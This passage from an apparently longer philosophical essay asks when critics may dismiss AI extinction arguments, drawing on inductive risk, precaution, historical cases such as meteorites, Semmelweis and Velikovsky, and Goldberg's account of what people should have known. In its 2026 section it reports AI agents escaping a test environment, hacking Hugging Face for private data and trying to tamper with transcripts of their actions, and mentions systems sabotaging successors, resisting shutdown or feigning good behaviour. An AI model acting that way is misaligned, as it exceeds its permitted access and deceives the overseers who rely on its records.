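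Comparing the two hours with the possible loss doesn't help the critic decide whether to investigate, because the comparison is the same for every letter. The critic needs a policy for all such claims, and nobody could investigate every claim whose stakes are high enough. Premise 4 of the argument from stakes is therefore defensible only if it is limited to claims that have something in their favour besides their stakes.

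### Stakes and the evidence needed to reject a claim

High stakes can also raise the amount of evidence a critic needs before rejecting a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid weighing the stakes. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

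Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion. Her examples came from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours, and classifying a doubtful slide meant risking either a false alarm or a missed danger.

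The effect of stakes on rejection is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, L the harm of wrongly dismissing it, and C the harm of wrongly taking it seriously. Dismissing it is the better choice only if

*p* × L < (1 − *p*) × C, or *p* < C ÷ (C + L)

If wrongly dismissing the risk is 99 times as bad as wrongly taking it seriously, a critic may dismiss it when they put its probability below 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who put the probability at 0.12%, could dismiss the risk in the first case but not in the second.

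Rudner's argument is about what people accept, and accepting something is partly a decision. Pragmatic encroachment is the more controversial view that stakes can affect whether a person knows something or is justified in believing it. On this view, a traveller who must not miss his train needs better evidence about it than he would if missing it didn't matter.

Jeremy Fantl, who defends ignoring some apparently flawless arguments, is also one of the best-known defenders of pragmatic encroachment, the view that high stakes can make knowledge harder to have. Together, these views make it harder for a critic to justify ignoring AI risk arguments, because Fantl's permission to ignore counterarguments depends on having knowledge. Many philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment and hold that stakes affect only what a critic may do with a belief, such as use it to advise a government.

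On either view, the relevant harm is the harm the critic's mistake would do, which may be very different from the harm the catastrophe would do. If Rosa, the hospital porter, wrongly tells a colleague that killer AI is rubbish, she makes a catastrophe no more likely, but a minister who wrongly tells a safety agency to stop work might make one more likely. So the minister needs a great deal of evidence to reject the AI risk argument, while Rosa needs no more than she would need to reject a film plot.

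These theories also contain no objection to ignoring a claim. A critic with no view about AI catastrophe hasn't accepted or rejected anything, so there is no threshold to meet. When the threshold rises, a critic who might miss it can either find more evidence or suspend judgment. This supports premise 3 of the charge of culpable dismissal, but not a general duty to investigate.

### Precaution

Bengio draws a stronger conclusion from the stakes. He thinks we need "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", and that with this much uncertainty it is rational to follow the precautionary principle, which roughly means guarding against a serious danger without waiting for proof. He would rather slow down and find a cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's lives to get it sooner.

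Precaution can be dangerous too. If it delays a cancer treatment, the people who die waiting also lose everything. Richards and colleagues add that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and that making extinction a global priority would draw attention away from surveillance, disinformation and workers' jobs. A rule against publishing the code of powerful AI systems might also reduce the risk of losing control of them but make it harder to prevent monopolies. So inductive risk applies to proponents as well. A person who demands a ban needs enough evidence to justify the harm the ban would do if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

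This is a much weaker objection to investigation. A government that funds a study of loss of control spends some money and researchers' time, and the results are useful whichever side they support. Richards and colleagues seem to agree. They want some research on low-probability extinction risks to continue, and object only to ranking AI extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### What earns a claim a hearing

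If large stakes aren't enough, a claim needs other features that set it apart from the mugger's. They should be fairly quick to check and hard to fake. Four seem useful:

- A stated mechanism. Someone has explained how the harm would come about, in steps that a critic could dispute one by one.
- Independent and informed endorsers. Several people who know the subject take the claim seriously, and they didn't all get it from one another.
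- Evidence that could have gone the other way. People have made observations that would have counted against the claim if they had turned out differently.
- Few rivals. Not many other claims do as well on these tests, so a person could afford to hear all of them.

The mugger meets none of these criteria. He explains his power by saying he comes from the Seventh Dimension, nobody vouches for him, he offers no test, and anyone else could make the same claim. The danger from asteroids meets the criteria easily, because we understand how impacts work, astronomers agree about the danger, and a lack of craters would have been evidence against it.

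A claim can deserve investigation and still be false. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They had a mechanism of sorts, and physicists checked it. The physicists rejected the claim because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars.

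The conditions can also exclude true claims. Someone who discovers a danger has no endorsers at first, and scientists have sometimes dismissed people who turned out to be right. So not everyone should require endorsement before considering a claim. Specialists can judge a proposed mechanism directly, and should sometimes listen to a lone colleague who has a good one. Most other people can't judge it themselves, so they can reasonably wait until a few specialists are interested.

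### The AI risk argument in late 2026

The AI risk argument does have a stated mechanism, and its supporters have recently made part of it much more precise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do still more of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are among the 22 authors. Whether progress would speed up depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the automated workforce, and progress fades.

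The paper cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. But the paper lists obstacles that might well slow it: shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months. It calls the evidence on computing power mixed and says there is no direct evidence on how far slow processes would hold progress back.

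Chan and colleagues explain in much less detail how faster progress could lead to extinction. They say that people might lose the opportunity and expertise to notice problems, that misaligned systems could sabotage their successors, and that some systems might keep operating beyond anyone's control. They mention extinction only as the extreme end of a range of outcomes. A critic could accept everything in the paper about *r* and still doubt sentence 4 of the core argument, that people couldn't stop such systems.

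The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over its content. Its advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The report treats loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity, and notes that experts disagree about both. This suggests that a broad group of specialists thinks the possibility of catastrophe deserves study, though the report doesn't claim that catastrophe is likely.

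Their independence is more doubtful. Bengio chaired the international report and co-wrote the September paper, and at least five of his co-authors on that paper, including Hinton, are also among the report's many authors, so it would be a mistake to count the two as separate verdicts. Several people who signed the September paper work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, although they signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

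People who are informed about AI aren't necessarily informed about every way it could kill people. Talking Points Memo, following Marcus, complains that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come. In Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender likewise asks for many kinds of expertise. This is a good objection to letting AI researchers settle the question, since an expert on neural networks may know nothing about vaccines or power grids. But it doesn't justify abandoning the investigation, because biologists and engineers can be brought into it.

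The year's incidents are most directly relevant to whether the evidence could have turned out differently. In July, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without authorisation, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

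Jerry Kaplan thinks the public has badly misunderstood this incident. He told Mounk that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' safety controls, which he compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. The thousand agents were copies of one program working in parallel. Kaplan denies that they "broke out" of anything and blames a badly designed test environment and the people responsible for it.

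Kaplan is right that the number of agents makes the story sound more sinister than it should, and that a secure test environment would have contained them. But the faulty environment explains only how the agents could get out, not why they used the opening or interfered with the transcripts. They might have stayed within the task, and critics could fairly have cited it if they had. The incident therefore gives some support to the claim that systems can use means nobody intended, but almost none to the claim that people couldn't stop them, since people did stop these agents.

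In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies. It is hard to tell whether tens of thousands is a lot without knowing how many tasks the models carried out in total.

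Researchers have also tried to test for the relevant abilities directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking whether systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software that runs them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews such studies and examines whether each measures what it claims to measure, whether it covers all of it, and whether the results bear on behaviour outside the laboratory. It finds loss of control only weakly plausible on this evidence, and attributes this to immature testing methods, not to a low risk. Proponents therefore can't fairly present these studies as proof, and critics can't take much comfort from them yet. A long series of better tests that found nothing would be reassuring.

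Some proponents of AI risk arguments say that a well-behaved system may only be pretending. That is possible, but if bad behaviour counts for the argument and good behaviour never counts against it, behavioural tests can't provide evidence either way. Proponents who say this should tell critics what other observation would change their minds.

Richards and colleagues, who are skeptical of the risk, set a good example by naming checkpoints that would make it more credible. These include fully automated supply chains, from mining to chip factories, and AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Until then, they argue, AI depends on people and would have reason to preserve them. Most of what has alarmed researchers in 2026 happened in software, so by this standard extinction is probably still distant. A proponent of the risk arguments would answer that software progress could bring the physical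 checkpoints closer very quickly, and Chan and colleagues want governments to watch for this.

LeCun, whom the press often groups with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, didn't take part in writing the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He has compared calls to regulate superhuman AI to calls in 1925 to regulate jet airliners. The comparison is a fair warning that nobody can write good safety rules for machines whose design is still unknown. It is weaker as a reason not to investigate the danger, and weaker still now that companies have to explain what their existing agents did. But LeCun knows the argument and says where he thinks it fails, so his absence from the paper is a reminder that informed people still disagree.

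Few other claims about human extinction do as well on these tests. The obvious candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and extreme climate change. Someone who gave two hours to each of them and to AI would spend twelve hours in total, and would only have to do it once. The thousand letters don't add to that time, because a reader can see in seconds that no informed person endorses them.

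Kaplan, who compared extinction by AI to an alien landing, thinks people worry about it mainly because of films. He could be right about the probability, and decades of stories about rebellious robots may well have made experts and the public too ready to believe in it. But specialists have described how AI could cause extinction, and a company has had to investigate what AI systems did in July, while neither has happened with aliens. Someone who has heard nothing about either danger can therefore reasonably ignore the aliens and read a summary of the argument about AI.

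## How science has treated claims it did not investigate

Proponents of AI risk arguments can name true claims that experts dismissed. Scientists once laughed at reports of stones falling from the sky, and doctors ignored a colleague who told them to wash their hands. Critics can answer with rejected claims that turned out to be worthless. But an example supports the charge of blameworthy dismissal only if the people who rejected the claim hadn't examined it, and in several of the famous cases they had.

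| Claim | Had those who rejected it examined it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stones fall from the sky | A few had, briefly | Most scientists agreed by 1803, about 30 years after a formal rejection |
| Handwashing prevents childbed fever | Some had, but many knew only a garbled version | Doctors came round over more than 30 years |
| Continents move | Yes, at length | Most geologists agreed after more than 50 years |
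| Bacteria cause ulcers | Yes, fairly quickly | Most doctors agreed after about ten years |
| Venus nearly hit the Earth | Many hadn't | Scientists still reject it |
| N-rays | Yes | Most physicists gave them up within two years |
| Polywater | Yes | Its main defender gave it up after about ten years |
| Cold fusion | Yes | Most physicists rejected it within months |

### Stones from the sky

Eighteenth-century scientists examined stones said to have fallen from the sky, although in the popular story they refused to look at the ones country people brought them. The sociologist Ron Westrum, in *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, dates the start of the meteorite controversy to 1772, when the French Academy of Sciences formally rejected three "thunderstones". The Academy had received them from independent sources, and its historian remarked on how alike they were. The chemist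 Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues analysed one and concluded that it hadn't fallen from the sky. According to *A Missed Connection*, another part of Westrum's study, they added that "true physicists" had always doubted such stones. Westrum thinks their examination was cursory.

Scientists also had a more general reason for doubt. In 1759 John Pringle, a future President of the Royal Society, wrote that he had read every account of fireballs he could find without meeting one well-attested fall. He thought that if fireballs really reached the ground, people would have had strong evidence of it long ago. In *Savants and Social Intelligence*, Westrum objects that this assumes the evidence would have reached Pringle. The Royal Society's own journal had printed a naturalist's report of a meteor striking the earth in Jamaica about 40 years earlier, and Pringle may not have known of it. Westrum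 calls the belief that one would have heard of any real reports the "fallacy of centrality".

The assumption would have been reasonable for less surprising events. But witnesses who expected ridicule kept quiet, so scientists saw few reports and had more reason to ridicule the next one. In 1790 perhaps 300 people saw stones fall on a community in the south of France. The story amused Saint-Amand, a professor at Agen, who asked for a formal deposition. *The Mechanism of Conviction* recounts that he was surprised to get one, signed by the mayor and the town attorney, along with a sample of the stones. His friend Bertholon, a physicist who edited a journal, told readers to pity a whole municipality that could swear to something "physically impossible".

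Eleven years later, Saint-Amand read about stones that the English chemist Edward Howard was analysing. They had come from several countries and looked identical to the sample from 1790. He still wasn't convinced, but he decided to suspend judgment.

Comparing reports and samples did most to change scientists' minds about meteorites. The German physicist Ernst Chladni spent three weeks in a library at Göttingen collecting reports of fireballs. In 1794, though he had never seen a meteorite, he published a book arguing that fireballs were solid bodies from space. Other physicists privately agreed with him, but he wouldn't publish their names in case it harmed their reputations. The chemist Edward Howard then found that iron meteorites contained nickel, and nobody had found iron and nickel combined in other rocks.

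On 26 April 1803 a huge number of stones fell near L'Aigle, about 70 miles from Paris, and the Institut de France sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. According to the American Astronomical Society (2018), he questioned a wide range of witnesses, considered their possible biases, and compared the fallen stones with the local rock. His report convinced nearly everyone that stones could fall from the sky. Many scientists had already moved from denial to uncertainty, and Biot himself had publicly accepted meteorites before his journey, so the title of Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Didn’t Believe in Meteorites Until 1803* is slightly oversimplified.

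Pringle is hard to blame for his mistake, since he searched for evidence and honestly reported finding none. Bertholon looks worse, but he had read the deposition, so his fault was how he weighed it. The naturalist G. A. De Luc is a harder case for anyone who thinks reading the evidence is enough to avoid blame. *Meteorites and Other Anomalies* notes that he knew the reports very well but gave them no credence until L'Aigle.

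### Handwashing, continents and ulcers

Ignaz Semmelweis worked at the Vienna General Hospital, which had one maternity clinic for training medical students and another for training midwives. In the early 1840s about 10% of the mothers in the students' clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 4% in the midwives' clinic. In 1847 Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying matter from autopsies on their hands, and he made them wash in a chlorine solution. The death rate in their clinic fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June.

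Semmelweis failed to persuade other doctors partly because he made his claim hard to examine. He did not publish a full account until 1861, and many doctors outside Vienna heard about his claim second-hand. They thought he was merely saying that childbed fever was contagious, which some British doctors had said for decades. He also insisted that decaying organic matter caused every case, so critics who knew of apparent exceptions thought they had refuted him. The usual explanation is that doctors were too proud to believe they had killed their patients. That was probably true of some, but several of the leading doctors in Vienna supported him.

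Semmelweis died in 1865. Doctors accepted his claim only as they came to accept that germs cause disease, helped by Joseph Lister's antiseptic surgery in the 1860s and Louis Pasteur's work on the bacteria in childbed fever in 1879. Of the four vindicated claims, this one best supports the charge of culpable dismissal. A doctor who had seen the Vienna figures could have tried handwashing for a month and counted the deaths, whatever he thought of the theory. One who had heard only that Semmelweis believed in contagion had a much better excuse.

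The history of continental drift gives the charge very little support. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. He pointed to matching fossils, rock formations and coastlines on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Geologists argued about his theory for years, including at a symposium in New York in 1926, and some of their objections were good. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents, and Wegener's figure for the speed at which Greenland was moving was much too high. Most geologists rejected the theory until the 1960s, when magnetic measurements showed that the sea floor was spreading. Those who rejected it were wrong, but many of them could have stated Wegener's argument and said which step they thought failed.

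The ulcer story is also partly a myth, because the specialists who doubted it had some evidence. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found curved bacteria in the stomachs of patients with gastritis and ulcers. Most specialists thought that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid. In 1954 an American researcher had looked for such bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach biopsies and found none, probably because he used an unsuitable stain. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis.

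Other laboratories were already finding Helicobacter pylori when Barry Marshall drank a culture of it in 1984, though people often say he had to poison himself because nobody would listen. Researchers spent most of the following decade working out whether the bacteria caused ulcers and whether killing them stopped ulcers from coming back. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacteria. Ten years was a long wait for people with ulcers, but much of that time was needed to run clinical trials.

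### Claims that failed after testing

Scientists also reject many claims because they have tested them. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays, and dozens of other researchers reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark. The experimenters still reported seeing the rays where the prism would have sent them.

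Polywater was a supposed new form of water, thick and slow to freeze, that Soviet chemists reported in the 1960s. Laboratories in several countries made it and published papers about it until chemists found that the samples were full of impurities. Boris Deryagin, its best-known champion, conceded this in 1973. Scientists rejected cold fusion faster. In March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Physicists and chemists around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and within about two months most had decided that it didn't work. Researchers funded by Google tried again in the 2010s and found no sign of fusion.

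These three examples support a physicist who deletes an email about a new cold fusion device, because she can rely on tests that other people have already done. They would support a critic who rejects the AI risk argument unread only if someone had shown that one of its premises was false.

### Polanyi's defence of dismissal

Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books Alexander found convincing when he was young, is the best example of someone whose work many scientists dismissed without reading it. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, argued from ancient myths that a comet had broken off from Jupiter, stopped the Earth's rotation, parted the Red Sea and become the planet Venus, all within the last 3,500 years.

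Juergens, in *Minds in Chaos*, a sympathetic account of Velikovsky, complains that scientists were indignant before Velikovsky's book was published. Some threatened to boycott the textbooks of its publisher, Macmillan, which transferred the book to another company. Velikovsky's defenders could be just as hasty. The columnist George Sokolsky attacked the boycott having read only excerpts of the book, according to *Velikovsky's Worlds in Collision* (2012).

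Astronomers could learn from magazine extracts that Velikovsky thought planets had recently left their orbits, and they could explain exactly why that was false, so they had little need to read all 401 pages of his book. Explaining this meets the standard for engaging with an argument, though it wouldn't qualify anyone to review the book's treatment of Egyptian history.

Velikovsky's supporters later claimed that he had been right about Venus. According to an article in the Grazian Archive, he had predicted its high temperature, which a space probe confirmed in 1962, but he also thought its clouds were largely hydrocarbons. In fact, its atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide and its clouds are sulphuric acid. A false theory can easily produce a true prediction, especially if it makes many predictions. In an article published by the Center for Inquiry (1980), a writer who had followed the space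 missions couldn't recall any report that Venus was a young planet that had been near the Earth 2,700 years ago.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that scientists were right to dismiss Velikovsky without investigating his claims. His general argument, in *The Republic of Science* (1962), is roughly that cranks, frauds and bunglers send journals far more papers than anyone could check. Scientists therefore have to judge first whether a claim is plausible, given what they already know, and turn away most claims that aren't. Polanyi accepted that this will sometimes suppress good work, but he thought that otherwise "cranks and dabblers" would ruin science for everyone.

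Polanyi's best example is an experiment that Lord Rayleigh, a respected physicist, published in 1947. It seemed to show that hydrogen atoms hitting a metal wire transferred up to a hundred electron volts of energy each to the wire. If correct, the result would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't find anything wrong with the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating, and as far as Polanyi could tell, they missed nothing by ignoring it.

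The physicists could disbelieve Rayleigh's result, and not merely ignore it, because they already knew so much about atoms. A critic of the AI risk argument may well lack that justification, because nobody has a theory of superhuman machines as well tested as the physicists' theory of hydrogen.

Polanyi's account of scientific authority makes this difference more important. He admits that no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but says that scientific opinion is reliable because each scientist can also judge neighbouring fields, and these overlaps connect all of science, from astronomy to medicine. This worked for Velikovsky's claims about orbits, which astronomers could judge. It works less well for claims about AI catastrophe, because judging them requires knowledge of machine learning, economics, security and a theory of how agents choose means to their goals, and few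 people know two of these well. Field's survey suggests that many AI researchers barely know the last one.

### Objections to Polanyi

Westrum accepts that scientists can't investigate every strange report, but thinks they can't then treat the lack of good reports as evidence. The people who laughed at meteorite reports helped to discourage them, and the lack of reports then seemed to justify the laughter. This is a good objection when ridicule keeps evidence hidden. Krueger describes a field where people dismissed worries about AI as science fiction, which suggests that ridicule once hid evidence there. Ridicule hides much less in 2026, when anonymous surveys let researchers say what they think without risking their reputations, and several of the best-known researchers have given their views under their own names.

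Others doubt that scientists judge plausibility impartially. Martin (1978) argues in *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour* that links to outside interests and a professional's stake in their own expertise also affect how scientists respond to unorthodox ideas. An AI researcher who calls catastrophe implausible has such a stake, as Bengio admits he had, and so does a safety researcher who calls it likely. These motives are a reason to look for a more impartial judge, but they don't show which side is wrong.

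The boycott of Macmillan is harder to defend than the astronomers' disbelief. The historian Steven Shapin, reviewing a history of the affair in the London Review of Books, describes how an editor and a museum scientist lost their jobs because of the pressure. Einstein thought Velikovsky's book was crazy, but he told an interviewer that pressuring a publisher to suppress it was evil. Polanyi's argument explains why scientists shouldn't spend their time on Velikovsky, but it doesn't justify a boycott, which takes more time than ignoring the book.

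A more serious objection is that wrongly dismissing a claim can harm other people. Polanyi accepts that scientists will sometimes suppress good work, saying "these risks have to be taken". If the physicists had been wrong about Rayleigh, somebody would have discovered the effect a few years later, but women died while doctors were wrong about Semmelweis. Polanyi's policy is much easier to justify when a mistake only delays a discovery. The AI risk argument is more like Semmelweis's claim because it is a warning, though that doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

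### Barber on resistance to discovery

The sociologist Bernard Barber gave the classic account of how scientists resist new ideas in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (*Science*, 1961). He thought people had written a great deal about religious opposition to science and very little about opposition from scientists. He traced scientists' resistance to several sources, including existing theories, ideas about proper method, rivalry between schools of thought, and the low standing of the person making the claim.

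One of his examples is about the father of Polanyi's Lord Rayleigh, also a distinguished physicist. The elder Rayleigh submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, but his name was somehow missing from it. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

This story counts against judging a paper by its author, since the committee had the paper in front of them and still got it wrong. A famous name would also have been a bad reason to believe the son's experiment. A reader who chooses papers by their authors' reputations needs to be ready to change their mind after reading them.

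Barber thought scientists were also unusually open-minded, and he didn't claim that they resist most good ideas. His examples show several ways they can go wrong. Westrum adds another that Barber's account doesn't cover well, because the eighteenth-century scientists were resisting reports from people outside science more than a discovery by a fellow scientist.

### Why the stories give no success rate

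Lists of outsiders who were later proved right are popular. Science for the Public's *Resistance to New Ideas* introduces one by saying that scientists initially rejected or ignored many of the great breakthroughs. This may well be true, but it doesn't show how many rejected claims are breakthroughs. Similarly, very few children who play football become professionals, even though most professionals played as children.

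To work out how often dismissed claims are right, we would have to count all of them, and nobody keeps records of the failures. Outsiders who are proved right have biographies written about them and sometimes win Nobel Prizes, while failed refutations of Einstein sent to physics departments end up being thrown away.

Stories about dismissed claims can mislead readers about how often such claims are true. Suppose that scientists dismiss 10,000 claims unread over a century and that 10 of them are true. Writers later tell the stories of 8 of the true ones, because they are inspiring, and 12 of the false ones, because they are funny. Of the claims in those 20 stories, 40% are true, compared with 0.1% of all the claims dismissed.

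Now suppose that scientists had dismissed only 100 claims, that 10 were true, and that writers told the same 20 stories. The share of dismissed claims that were true would be 10%, a hundred times higher, but readers would see no difference. So the stories can't show whether dismissing claims unread is a good policy.

A true claim that nobody ever checks looks just like a false one. In the first example, 50 of the 9,990 supposedly false claims might be true. Even a historian with complete records could count only the claims that somebody eventually investigated.

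Critics face the same problem when they list failed predictions of doom. These lists are long and should make anyone cautious about the next prediction. But they tend to omit people who warned of a danger that others then prevented, and they could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

Even a reliable success rate for all dismissed claims would be of limited use in judging AI risk arguments. Most of those claims come from people with no standing in the field, while Hinton and Bengio are among the most respected researchers in theirs. A better comparison would be how often warnings from a field's own leaders come true when many of their colleagues disagree, but there are so few examples that adding or removing one could change the rate a great deal. This is one reason to use quick checks on a claim itself, such as whether informed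 people take it seriously, rather than how often outsiders in general have been right.

Michael Gordin, the historian whose book Shapin reviewed, warns in WHYY's *The shadows of science* that people on the fringe copy whatever marks of respectability scientists choose, which weakens those checks. If scientists value peer review, people on the fringe start their own peer-reviewed journals. An endorsement is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from someone who had a reputation before taking up the cause.

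### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed when he read a report of the speech in *The Times*. While walking through London, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. Physicists discovered fission in uranium five years later, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942.

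Stuart Russell tells this story in *Human Compatible*, stressing that less than a day passed between Rutherford's confident denial and Szilard's idea. He concludes that it would be unwise to bet against anyone finding the missing breakthroughs for human-level AI. The example is effective because Rutherford knew more about the subject than almost anyone alive.

The story is also a little less dramatic than it sounds. In 1933 Szilard had no idea which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years investigating the wrong ones. Rutherford may not have been as certain as he seemed. The physicist and historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on atomic energy. Rutherford had clearly examined the question, so his mistake is evidence that experts can be wrong, but it tells us nothing about people who dismiss arguments unread.

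Rutherford's mistake about atomic energy is enough to refute a critic who says that a technology must be far off whenever the best expert in the field says so. But one case can't show how often experts make this mistake, or whether they more often make the opposite one. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Someone who knew only that story might conclude that AI experts always expect too much.

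Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the experiments he had in mind, in which physicists fired charged particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. But in 1932, in Rutherford's own laboratory, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, which has no charge and can enter a nucleus much more easily. A listener in Leicester didn't need to be a better physicist than Rutherford to ask whether his reasons applied to neutrons. Similarly, someone who hears an AI researcher call catastrophe a fantasy because today's chatbots make silly mistakes can ask whether that reason applies to the systems that companies plan to build next.

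## What different roles require

A doctor who told patients in 2005 that stress causes stomach ulcers should have known better, even if he had never come across the research on bacteria. A plumber who told a friend the same thing was only repeating what most people used to believe. The two might have had the same evidence, but people could fairly expect more of the doctor. What we can fairly expect of people who dismiss AI risk arguments may also depend on their roles.

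### Goldberg on what people should have known

In *Should have known*, Sanford Goldberg argues that a person should have known something when three conditions hold:

1. Somebody else has, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what the person knows or how carefully they have looked into it.
2. The person could meet that expectation only by knowing the fact in question.
3. The person doesn't know it.

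Expecting something of people in this sense means holding them to a standard, not predicting what they will do. A patient can expect her doctor to read medical journals even if she is fairly sure he doesn't.

Many such expectations come from people's roles in social practices. *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Goldberg's book on the subject, gives several of his examples. We expect the head of a university department to know its policies, and people who share a home may expect each other to check the whiteboard on the fridge. Jonathan Matheson discusses another example in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*. Minh, a lawyer, mastered the law relevant to a lawsuit a year ago. The law in that area rarely changes, and a colleague he trusts wrongly tells him that it hasn't changed since. Minh's evidence supports his belief that it hasn't, but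 he had a professional responsibility to check for himself.

Goldberg thinks Minh's belief is defective, not just his conduct. He holds that a person's belief isn't justified if others are entitled to expect her to have evidence that would undermine it, even if she has never seen that evidence. Benton explains in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had* that, on this view, a belief can be no better justified than it is on the evidence the person has, and no better than it would be if she also had the evidence she should have had.

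Suppose that what Martin, the newspaper columnist, has read makes it reasonable for him to be 99% confident that there will be no AI catastrophe. If the summary he deleted would have reduced this to 95%, he is justified in being at most 95% confident. If it would have left him at 99%, his belief is as well justified as before, although he still failed his readers by not reading it. Proponents of AI risk arguments can therefore say that a critic should have read them, but they can't use Goldberg's principle to show that his belief is unjustified unless they first show that the unread arguments are good.

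Goldberg also says that people who should have known something aren't always to blame for not knowing it. Inés should have known what the AI risk argument says, but she had a good excuse for getting it wrong in her lecture, because she was repeating a reliable colleague's mistake.

Benton finds the ceiling odd. If Martin finally read the summary and found evidence against his belief, his justification ought to fall then, but on Goldberg's view it had already fallen. Matheson proposes a simpler description, calling a belief "robustly justified" if it fits the evidence and the person gathered that evidence responsibly. Minh's belief fits his evidence but isn't robustly justified. An evidentialist can then say that something is wrong with Minh's belief without letting evidence he has never seen affect its ordinary justification. The choice between these views makes little difference when judging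 critics, since both imply that people in some roles have to look further than others.

### When a practice expects too little

If roles get their duties from social practices, a bad practice might excuse people too easily. In *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* (2024), Simion imagines a society that doesn't share information about sexual assault. No practice there entitles people to expect others to take victims' testimony seriously, so Goldberg's theory seems to imply that people there are allowed to ignore it. A society that actively distrusted victims would be worse still. Simion objects that people can't reduce the value of a victim's testimony simply by becoming more sexist.

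According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Goldberg thinks a practice is legitimate only if it has widely acknowledged standards, nobody has seriously challenged it, and its standards help people form reliable beliefs. These conditions could rule out an expectation that everyone distrust victims, but they can't create an expectation that is missing. The reviewer also suspects circularity, because Goldberg wants to explain why reliable belief matters by appealing to what people may expect of one another, and then uses reliability to decide what they may expect.

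The problem in AI research is that researchers haven't expected one another to know the arguments about catastrophic risk. If Krueger is right that they have long dismissed such worries as science fiction, a young researcher who had never read the arguments would have met every standard her colleagues held her to. Goldberg allows that morality, as well as a profession's practices, entitles people to expect things of one another. His best answer is probably that the public could expect researchers to know about a danger their work might create, even if their colleagues didn't.

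Courts have faced the same problem in negligence cases. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges north from Virginia. Four other tugs with similar tows took shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, and three of their captains later testified that they had heard radio forecasts of worsening winds. The *Hooper*'s radio was practically useless, and the *Montrose* had an ineffective home-made set. Both tugs carried on into a gale off New Jersey and each lost a barge, though they rescued the crews.

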